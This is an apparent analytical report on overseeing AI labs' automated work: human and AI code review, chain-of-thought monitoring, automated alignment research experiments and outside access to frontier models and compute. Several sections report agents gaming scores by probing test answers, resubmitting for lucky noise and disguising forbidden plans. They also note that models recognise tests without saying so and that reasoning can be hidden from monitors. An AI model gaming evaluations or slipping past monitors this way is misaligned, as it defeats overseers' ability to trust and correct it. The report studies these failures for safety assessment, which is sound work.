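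Suppose agents propose 100,000 changes, of which 1,000 are high-stakes, and a program identifies 95% of those for human review. People never see the other 50, some of which will look like routine maintenance. For example, the misconfigurations that exposed models' private reasoning to Anthropic's reward program might have seemed minor to anyone who saw only the settings. Agents or engineers in a hurry also have a reason to describe a change as routine if that gets it through faster.

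An assessor can estimate how many changes are wrongly classed as low-stakes by asking experts to check a random sample of them. The lab should also define the categories in advance. The company that He and colleagues studied began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval only late in the study period, after human review had fallen behind, and it counted those changes toward its target for merged work in the same way as changes reviewed by people.

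### Using AI reviewers

AI reviewers can read everything and catch real mistakes, including about a third of the bugs in Anthropic's check of past claude.ai incidents, but they don't necessarily make the work manageable for people. *Level Up!*, a 2026 study of code review, surveyed developers and found that those who had adopted AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace than those who hadn't. Adopters used it to understand changes and decide where to look first, and many thought it improved quality and speed. Teams with the heaviest loads may have been the most eager to adopt it, in which case the comparison would understate its benefit.

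Some companies have already gone further. The study quotes the instructions that one, StrongDM, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Copies of one model often miss the same flaws, and an agent's reasoning can persuade the monitor that is checking it. People may also trust an AI reviewer too much. Lermen points out that people check a competent automated process less after its first few results turn out to be correct, as psychologists have found with other kinds of automation. False alarms make this worse. He also argues that using AI to oversee AI is circular, because a lab needs a reliable, aligned AI to do the overseeing, and nobody yet knows how to build one and verify it. This objection goes too far for ordinary bugs, since a reviewer with bad goals would still be useful if people could check each bug it reported, but it is strong where a lab relies on the AI reviewer's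 statement that nothing is wrong.

### Reading summaries of models' reasoning

A lab can also have software read the agents' chains of thought and summarise them for people. A chain of thought may reveal an intention that can't be seen in the finished work, and researchers from most major labs have jointly argued that chains of thought offer a valuable opportunity for oversight. But a summary can leave out the one sentence that mattered, especially if it has to be thousands of times shorter than the original.

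Even a perfect summary of a model's written reasoning would miss anything the model didn't write down. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, in which measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that it recognised a test in about 29% of transcripts, though it mentioned this in only about 1%. Such measurements can be wrong, but the difference is large enough to doubt that written reasoning fully records what a model has registered.

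Written reasoning could become less informative. Researchers have trained models to do part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, and have shown that models can use meaningless filler text to do hidden calculations. An agent told to make its successor more efficient might adopt such a method without intending to escape oversight. OpenAI warned in September 2026 that "more capable systems can become harder to monitor" and said it couldn't assume that safety work would keep pace.

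When reviewers rely on summaries of agents' work, a lab can partly protect against missed problems by also recording what each agent did, such as the files it changed and the commands it ran. An assessor could then give one group of reviewers the summaries and another the full records for the same tasks, and compare the problems they find. If the summary readers miss more problems as models improve, the lab should stop counting the reading of summaries as human review.

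### Could automated review be better?

At the company He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment even before AI wrote most of the code. Some of the fear about losing human review assumes that it used to work well, but a tired engineer who clicks "approve" provides little protection. An AI reviewer can read the ten-thousandth change as carefully as the first, run tests on it and compare it with the whole codebase. Anthropic's figure of a third is especially encouraging because its engineers had missed all those bugs.

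But that comparison favours the AI because it includes only bugs that people missed. It doesn't measure how many bugs Claude would miss that people catch. The result supports using both human and AI review, but doesn't establish whether either could replace the other.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't substitute for human understanding without proof that it is adequate. That standard is demanding, and human review has never met it either. A fairer test would give people and AI the same work. A lab could plant flaws in real changes and randomly assign each change to people, an AI reviewer or both, without telling the reviewers which changes contain flaws. It should record false alarms, time taken and the severity of the flaws each group missed. If people catch 60% of the flaws and the AI catches 70%, the lab would need about 360 planted flaws in each group to have an 80% chance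 of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The flaws should include bad research conclusions and subtle damage to training data as well as software bugs. Automated review could easily be better than human review at finding bugs but worse at judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion. The trial should also include deliberate sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues describe a test, which Chan and colleagues call oversight red-teaming, in which a lab instructs an AI system to subvert the lab's research and checks whether its usual oversight would catch the attempt. An AI reviewer that beats people at finding accidental flaws but not deliberate ones would be useful for a first review but unreliable as the final safeguard.

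Even if the AI reviewer clearly won the trial, reviewing changes would still teach engineers how the system works, which they need to know when the AI reviewer fails or two reviewers disagree. A lab could preserve that knowledge in other ways, such as the comprehension audits, so this is a reason to measure people's understanding separately rather than to make them read every line. The lab would also have to repeat the trial for each new model, because a reviewer that catches one model's mistakes may miss the next model's.

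## Judging whether automated safety research can keep pace

If people can't review everything a lab's agents produce, the lab has to rely more on AI systems to find alignment errors and work out how to prevent them. The hope is that agents will speed up alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, as much as they speed up capability research, which aims to extend what those systems can do. So far agents have done very well on alignment problems that are scored automatically and badly on open-ended research. A lab needs both kinds of work to make a safety case, the argument that a model is safe to use.

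### The hope and its conditions

In his 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for automating safety research. Better AI can speed up both capability research and safety research. If it speeds up only a lab's capability research, while safety still depends on slow and scarce people, he thinks those people will probably run out of time unless the lab holds back or the safety problem turns out to be easy.

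His target is an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People would first have to align this AI researcher, which he thinks is much easier than aligning a superintelligence, and would then work on the harder problem with its help.

Whether automated safety research can keep pace depends on three conditions. The lab must be able to tell whether the AI's research is good. The AI must not be scheming (secretly working towards its own goals), or the lab must be able to get safe, useful research out of it anyway. And the lab must spend enough time, compute and staff on the work. Carlsmith thinks any of these conditions could plausibly fail, but he still sees a real chance of success.

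Some kinds of research are much harder to judge than others. In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" work, people only have to check whether a score improved. Experimental science is harder to judge because people have to decide what a result means, but they can test their interpretation with another experiment. In conceptual research, such as working out what could go wrong with a future system, they can only think and argue. People have a much weaker record of judging research this way, as the lasting disagreements in philosophy suggest.

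Carlsmith would automate the experimental work early and use it to find better ways to judge the conceptual work. For example, a lab could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use that AI to reach the same results. If they can, people may also be able to use AI to judge alignment research they couldn't assess alone.

### A problem with one score

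Anthropic tested the easiest case in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to find ways of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to teach it. The weak teacher stands in for people, and the strong student for an AI that is smarter than they are. The measure of success was:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

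The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on a task that involved comparing chatbot answers. Their best method recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

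The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see their score each time, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on that test. Some also cheated. An agent could work out the correct answer to a test question by changing one prediction and watching whether the score rose. On a mathematics dataset, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, which made the teacher irrelevant. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that Wen and colleagues caught and disqualified such entries. But the researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to patch the environment.

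Results on new data are a better guide. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report describes one that had recovered 0.78, so the trial doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would work on a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect the gain was small because they used a simple way of getting judgements from the model. They also warn that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given, which is a good reason to expect their methods to work less well on other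 models or data.

The experiment partly supports the hope that automated safety research can keep pace. Agents that can easily try hundreds of ideas may not need a researcher's sense of which ones are promising. The scarce skill then becomes designing a test that shows which ideas worked.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Instead of a single score, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave AI agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes.

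A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 20% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 60%, but a geometric mean of about 50% (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). A method that makes no progress on any one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

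Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did better in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents situations to provoke bad behaviour. These checks make the result more convincing than April's, because an agent can't pass them just by tuning its method to the benchmarks it sees.

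The check on the models' general abilities was much weaker. Chen and colleagues explain that it could miss a drop of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could have been chance, but the fact that all ten scores fell suggests that the safety training made the models worse at following instructions.

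The comparison with people exaggerates the agents' advantage because it sets the best methods from long searches against the average human proposal. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the proposals from six human researchers closed an average of 20%. Anthropic says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal for deception.

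The comparison also favored the agents. The 28 people averaged 2.5 years of work on AI safety and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, random variation would make one look best. If chance typically shifted scores by 3 points, the top method would appear about 8 points better than it was.

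Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the comparison as direct. A fairer trial would give people the same scores, computers and number of attempts as the agents, then test each side's final choice on new data. The agents might well still win, because they cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150. Human ideas also gave the agents no measurable advantage, since 30 runs that started from one did about as well as 30 that didn't.

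The agents sometimes cheated, though less often than many people feared. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so the true number could be higher.

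In the test closest to a lab's real problem, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early checkpoint of a production model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its best method used only about 2,400 training examples.

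This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one. But the two models were almost equally capable (156 and 158 on the ECI), and Sonnet 5 chose its winner using the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, when some alignment errors begin.

### Research that nobody can score

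Both experiments used a benchmark to judge whether a method worked. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, consider what happens when no such benchmark exists. They argue that automated alignment research could lead a lab to conclude that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

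The argument starts with a lab that needs an overall safety assessment before using its next model. This assessment is an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming. The lab can't test this by giving the model a chance to cause a catastrophe, so it has to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or measurements of the model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much that evidence reveals about the model's behaviour in real use.

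Bowkis and colleagues call such a judgement a fuzzy task, because it has no clear criteria for success and experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus, even though nobody can fully specify what one looks like. The dangerous tasks are those where people make systematic errors, because an agent trained on their approval learns to make the mistakes they approve of.

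Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be harder for reviewers to find in agents' safety research than in human research. Training agents to produce work that people approve of removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it. Later, they may produce arguments that people can't follow.

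Other sciences have recovered from serious errors because later experiments exposed them. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, the experiment that exposes the mistake might be the release of a misaligned model. This is the strongest part of the argument, because it explains why ordinary scientific progress may not be enough. The concern applies less to models too weak to cause irreversible harm, since a lab can still learn from their failures.

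### Correct results, wrong conclusion

A safety assessment can also be wrong even if every study in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If all ten depend on the same unproven theory of how models behave, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would.

An example with two tests shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming, so the odds are 4 to 1 that it isn't. A model that isn't scheming passes the first test 90% of the time, and a scheming one passes 30% of the time. A pass therefore triples the odds that the model isn't scheming, to 12 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

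The model then passes a second test with the same pass rates. What the lab should conclude depends on how the tests are related.

| Relation between the tests | Odds that the model isn't scheming | Chance that it is |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 to 1 | 2.7% |
| A scheming model that passed the first test passes the second 60% of the time | 18 to 1 | 5.3% |
| The second test always gives the same result as the first | 12 to 1 | 7.7% |

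A lab that wrongly assumes the tests are independent will report a risk of 2.7% when the true risk could be almost three times as high. With ten such tests, it would report a risk of about 1 in 236,000, but if every test repeated the first, the risk would still be 1 in 13. Agents make this mistake easier because they can produce many studies, often with the same model and methods.

An assessor can ask the lab to list the assumptions behind each piece of evidence, then recalculate the risk with the most widely shared assumption removed. This will catch only the shared assumptions that somebody knows about. Bowkis and colleagues discuss breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, but some of those may still be fuzzy, and current methods don't solve how to combine related answers. Another approach is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, but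 a lab can't easily confirm that it has without being able to judge the harder task.

The paper makes an argument and doesn't measure how often such errors occur. It also doesn't rule out Carlsmith's plan. Both treat conceptual work as the hardest to judge, and they differ mostly in how optimistic they are that experiments can make judging it easier.

### What happened on less tidy tasks

Three case studies by the AI safety research organisation Arcadia Impact show how hard it can be to judge even a single project. In each, several Claude agents submitted work to a leaderboard. Staff also interrupted copies of the agents' conversations to ask the agents what they were trying to do, and another model judged how well the answers and behaviour matched the researcher's intentions.

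One project was to teach a model invented combinations of concepts. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher thought the project had gone well. The interviews revealed lapses that the researcher had missed, though they didn't ruin the project. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had submitted more than ten near-identical entries to exploit random variation in the score.

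In another project, the agents had to install a backdoor (a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger) that would survive further training. They reached the top of the scoring scale almost immediately, then invented harder tests and found a method that worked. Arcadia Impact considers this by far the most successful of the projects, perhaps because the agents no longer had a score to improve. But the agents' descriptions became so full of private shorthand that people struggled to check what they had done.

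In the last project, the agents' task was to write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions, and an AI judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents had discovered that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. Telling them to return to research didn't solve the problem. When the project was repeated, the researcher dismissed the whole run as worthless, but the interviews showed that some agents had done real research.

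Researchers were too trusting in one case and too dismissive in another. There were too few projects to tell how common either mistake is. The blog task may also have encouraged bad behaviour by fixing the conclusion in advance. Agents can lie in interviews, so a lab should check their answers against records of what they did.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better-qualified judges. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each paper. The researchers who had written the papers, after months of work on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

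The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

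The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and got similar results, so the failure wasn't limited to one model. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to test some.

The August experiment also used Opus 4.8. The model could improve its work through about 150 attempts when it had a benchmark to guide it, but failed to recognise when its work was good enough without one. Success on scored alignment problems therefore isn't evidence that an agent can plan a safety programme or write a sound safety case.

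### Does capability research gain more?

Lermen argues that automation favours capability research because its results are easier to score and verify. If a model solves more programming problems, an automated researcher can measure the improvement and build on it. Honesty and a lack of interest in power are harder to define and measure. A model might also fake good behaviour if it detects a test, whereas it can't easily fake the ability to solve a hard problem. Lermen cites a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and people scored 0.92.

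The August experiment is a partial answer because it shows that agents can make quick progress on at least some alignment failures. Labs also have commercial reasons to fix many of them, since customers don't want a model that deceives them or ignores instructions. But agents can work this way only on failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures appear only during days of work and are expensive to observe.

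Carlsmith, by contrast, argued in an essay published a year before Lermen's paper that poor judgement should slow capability research too, because such research involves choosing experiments and interpreting results, not just raising scores. The results for the two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test are consistent with this, since agents failed at open-ended research in general. Carlsmith adds that alignment experiments often need less compute, and that companies have strong incentives to solve the problem of judging difficult work because they want to automate many other jobs.

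He doesn't think this removes the imbalance. Labs may learn to judge difficult work only after capability research has accelerated. Mistakes also have different consequences. A bad idea in capability research might waste a training run, while a bad safety case might lead a lab to release a model it can't control.

Lermen's claim is probably right about the direction of the effect, but nobody has established its size. To illustrate a possible size with Amdahl's law, suppose agents do scoreable work ten times faster and speed up nothing else. If scoreable work takes 80% of the time in capability research and 40% in alignment research, capability research goes about 3.6 times as fast and alignment research only about 1.6 times (1 / (0.6 + 0.04)). A lab could make up the difference by putting about 2.3 times as many resources into alignment, if output grows in proportion. It could also slow its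 capability research.

These percentages are invented, but researchers' time records could supply real ones. A lab could also repeat Kirgis and colleagues' test with equal numbers of unpublished alignment and capability papers, and have the original authors grade the agents' work. If the agents did much better on the capability papers, and the lab wasn't giving alignment extra people or time, its safety research would probably be falling behind.

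## Measuring who can use the strongest AI tools

Outside researchers could add people and ideas to a lab's safety work, but only if they can use models about as good as the lab's own. Their access depends on four things, each of which needs its own measure. Permission is whether the company or a government lets them use a model at all. Time is how long they wait after others have it. Price is what a given piece of work costs, and quantity is how much compute they can pay for. For example, a doctoral student may be allowed to use a new model on the day it comes out and be able to afford an afternoon of it, but can't run a thousand agents for a week as the lab can.

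### Permission

The simplest measure of permission is the number of users a company has admitted, divided by the number who need the model. Anthropic's announcements allow a rough calculation for Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 7 April, reports that the company gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic didn't plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The partners were to repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) calls this a departure from how companies had previously released frontier models.

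In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* names India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the total is only 200,000, the 200 or so it had admitted were 0.1%.

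For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to choose 150 organisations, but a small hospital outside the programme has to wait for others to make repairs. Because Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, the restriction also kept its coding and research abilities from everyone outside the programme, including people with no interest in hacking.

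Anthropic has since made the restriction much narrower. In November 2026, it launched two versions of one underlying model. *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the public version, which passes many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the other, which only vetted security teams and life scientists can use. Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a test of scientific work by agents, so a physicist probably loses very little by using the public version, though a biologist could lose a good deal more.

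Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that early tests found about 55% fewer unnecessary safety blocks than with Fable 5.1. An assessor would need the earlier rate to judge how much this improves access. If Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked 2% of a biologist's questions, the new rate of 0.9% is a nuisance, but a drop from 20% to 9% would still leave some projects impractical.

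OpenAI's Daybreak programme sorts cybersecurity users into tiers. The Blue tier offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and the Red tier offers models for finding flaws and testing whether attackers could exploit them (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, describes the newest of these models.

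The checks on users can be light. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics startup, joined the Blue tier by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He had GPT-5.6 Sol examine some code he knew, and two hours later it had found a severe flaw affecting servers that run Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. Justicz complains that OpenAI has since made the Blue tier worse at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, access became less useful without any change in the number of people who had it, so counting users would miss the decline. An assessor could detect it by running the same tasks through each tier every month.

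Governments can also withdraw permission to use a model. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered people inside the United States, including the company's foreign staff, and the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. It later restored Fable 5 and, with the government's approval, made Mythos 5 available again to a set of US organisations. A university that builds a long project around one model therefore risks losing access suddenly, even if nobody there has misused it.

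### Time

To measure the delay in outside access to a model, an assessor needs the date the lab's own staff first used it and the date each outside group got it. Labs rarely publish the first date, but an assessor can estimate the delay in three cases.

Anthropic was polling its researchers about their work with Mythos Preview in March 2026. The public got comparable abilities in June, when the company released Fable 5, so staff were at least two months ahead. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are versions of the model METR called Model 3, which finished training in August or September and reached customers in November, roughly one to three months later. The gap was shorter for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which the company was running by mid-October and gave to approved users about three weeks later.

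Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent ten days searching the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers. The search found 2,300 possible bugs and produced 948 working ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine. Over the same ten days, other contributors patched a little over 100 bugs of this kind. OpenAI is reporting its findings to the kernel's developers, starting with the most critical, but everyone else who ran Linux depended on OpenAI to use its head start well.

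A delay also matters more when research goes faster:

capability gap = delay × rate of progress

Before October 2025, Anthropic's models improved by about 15 points a year on its capabilities index, so a two-month delay left the public 2.5 points behind the company's staff. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, the same delay leaves the public almost 5 points behind. The gap can therefore widen even if a lab holds models back no longer than before. An assessor should ask labs for the gap in points as well as in weeks.

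Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, limit how long any restriction can keep an ability from spreading. Epoch AI has estimated that they trail the best closed models by about four months. In June, Anthropic gave a longer estimate for its most advanced models, expecting many other companies to have something like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. At least one rival seems to have caught up sooner in coding. In Anthropic's own comparison, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, beat Fable 5.1 on both coding tests (42.8% to 32.4% and 65.5% to 56.3%). Those tests don't measure hacking, and the lag in a particular skill can be much longer than the average.

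Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back or check who uses it. Fernholz reports that security professionals complain of having to work without frontier models while attackers use open-weight ones with the safeguards removed. The complaint is fair but incomplete, because those attackers are using weaker models, and a delay of a few months can be enough to patch the worst flaws. But if a lab keeps restricting an ability after a good open-weight model has it, the restriction hurts people who obey the rules most.

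### Price

The price of a given level of ability is falling quickly, as Anthropic's prices for its strongest models show. The September figures are from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

| Model and date of price | Who could buy it | Million input tokens | Million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Glasswing participants, once their free credits ran out | $25 | $125 |
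| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | The public | $10 | $50 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | The public | $8 | $40 |

The price per token fell by 68% in seven months, even though the later models are generally more capable. But the cost of completing a task also depends on how many tokens the model writes. If a newer model writes three times as many tokens to complete the same task, the task costs 96% as much as before (0.32 × 3). An assessor should therefore record what it costs to complete the same set of tasks with each new model.

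The price of new input tokens can also make agents look more expensive than they are, because agents repeatedly reread their earlier work, which is charged at a lower price. Anthropic cut that price by 75% in September. With Fable 5.2, rereading costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the price of new input. Rereading 500,000 tokens a hundred times would cost $10, compared with $400 at the full input price.

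Users can also pay to wait less. Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that works up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, and vetted users can buy the same for Mythos 5.2. A company racing a competitor may find the extra speed well worth the price, but a researcher who used fast mode on a fixed grant would get half as much work done.

A university can now buy the best AI abilities of last spring for about a third of the price per token, but training a rival to the frontier models is moving further beyond its budget. In the newsletter issue *Import AI 455*, Clark notes that experiments keep getting larger. He expects a model to train its successor on a small scale first, partly because frontier models are so expensive.

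### Quantity

Spending more on AI agents buys more labour, so two people who use the same model at the same price can get very different amounts of work from it.

| Use | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Justicz's search for several exploitable flaws | $5,000 |
| A year's tokens for the median OpenAI researcher | $140,000 |
| 1,000 agents working for 30 hours | $120,000–$660,000 |
| OpenAI's ten-day search of the Linux kernel | $1.2 million |
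| A year's tokens for a researcher in OpenAI's top tenth | More than $1.6 million |

The yearly figures are the daily spending that OpenAI reported multiplied by 230 working days. The 30-hour case is based on an Anthropic demonstration in which 1,000 Fable agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic didn't publish the cost, so the range is based on the $4 to $22 an hour that agents cost in Anthropic's two alignment experiments. Those agents ran on older models and did different work, so the true cost could fall outside this range.

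The median OpenAI researcher would spend Justicz's whole budget in about eight days. His result shows that a skilled person can find something serious with a modest sum, but he searched a piece of code where he had already found a bug, while OpenAI could search broadly.

The kernel search also shows why an assessor should measure quantity separately from price. Each working exploit cost OpenAI about $1,279, far less than the $20,000 that Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, has historically paid for one of this kind. But repeating the search would still cost $1.2 million, and few university departments have that much to spend on a ten-day experiment. Compute spending per researcher is probably the best single measure of quantity, and an assessor could compare it between a lab and the outside groups that study its models.

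### Deciding who gets scarce compute

If people want more compute than the available chips can supply, lower prices can't give everyone what they want. Clark doubts that markets will allocate compute well and expects decisions about who gets it to become politically charged. The usual economic reason for such doubts is that buyers bid according to what they can earn from their work, which may be much less than its value to society.

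Suppose a company auctions 1,000 hours of agent time. An advertising firm expects to earn $50,000 from using it. A university team would use it for research worth $500,000 to patients with a neglected disease, but has a grant of only $20,000. The advertising firm outbids the team, and society loses $450,000 of benefit. Anthropic (2026) makes a similar point in its institute's research agenda, citing drug discovery and materials science as fields that receive less investment than their value warrants. Anthropic also asks whether labs can improve models for such work when markets steer improvement towards private returns.

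There is also a good case for allocating compute through markets. High prices encourage companies to build more data centres, which eventually eases the shortage, whereas someone who allocates compute by judgement can judge badly or favour friends. Glasswing's first partners included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services sell Anthropic's models. These companies also maintain software that much of the world relies on, so there were sound reasons to choose them, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the business relationships influenced the choice.

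Companies already set some compute aside. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations if divided equally. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI offers $1 billion in credits to defenders, enough for more than 800 searches the size of the one it ran on Linux. But these credits pay for cybersecurity, which the labs' own models helped make urgent, and don't help a team studying a neglected disease. A government could help that team by buying compute and awarding it on the merits of each proposal, as many science funders already do with telescope time.

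### What researchers outside the labs use

Permission and money don't guarantee that people will use a tool. For Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. Of these, 81% had used AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Use was very uneven:

- By field, 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists used agents, compared with 6% in public health and 4% in education.
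- By seniority, just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them, and less than half that share of tenured professors.
- By gender, people with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use them as people with typically female names.
- By university, researchers at the top 25 institutions were 40% more likely to use them than researchers elsewhere.

Anyone could buy these agents, so permission doesn't explain the differences. Money may explain part of the gap between universities, but it can't be the main cause of the gap by seniority, since doctoral students rarely have larger budgets than professors. The gender gap remained between men and women in the same discipline and at the same career stage. It was slightly larger among people who had already tried AI, so getting more women to try a chatbot probably wouldn't close it.

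The 20% figure is probably too high for social scientists as a whole, because the survey recruited people for a study that offered free Claude accounts. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* (Yang, 2026) found that only about 2.1% of scientists whose GitHub profiles were linked to their ORCID (a researcher's identification number) used Anthropic's coding agent in February. It also found higher use among senior scientists than mid-career scientists, which doesn't match the survey. The sample includes only scientists with a public coding profile, so it probably leaves out many of the professors who no longer write code.

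Agent users in Anthropic's survey had posted about 75% more working papers than comparable colleagues over six months, but there was no evidence that they had submitted more papers to journals. Agent users may have been more productive to begin with. The study's next stage gives Claude Code to researchers chosen at random, which should help to settle this and will show what access does for people who might not have sought it out.

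AI safety researchers outside the labs can use the public version of Fable 5.2, but Anthropic's verification programmes are for security teams and life scientists. In June the company listed safety testers among the groups it wanted to admit next. Until it admits them, if they try to study why Claude models broke into real systems during tests, the public version may pass the relevant questions to Opus 4.8, which is not the model they are trying to study.

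Safety researchers can examine an open-weight model's internal activity and retrain it freely. Van der Weijden and colleagues, for example, retrained open-weight models to study subliminal learning. But these models lag behind the strongest ones, and universities can usually afford to retrain only small models. With a frontier model, outsiders mostly see only its answers, and by then the lab's staff have moved on to a newer model. The alignment errors that matter most may appear only in models that outside researchers can't yet use.

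## Testing whether unequal access widens economic inequality

A firm that gets a better model a few months before its competitors may earn more during those months. This widens inequality beyond that period only if the extra earnings bring a further advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen. Better AI raises output, higher output pays for more compute, and labs use the compute to build better AI. Output can mean a country's total production or one company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop is already running at individual AI companies.

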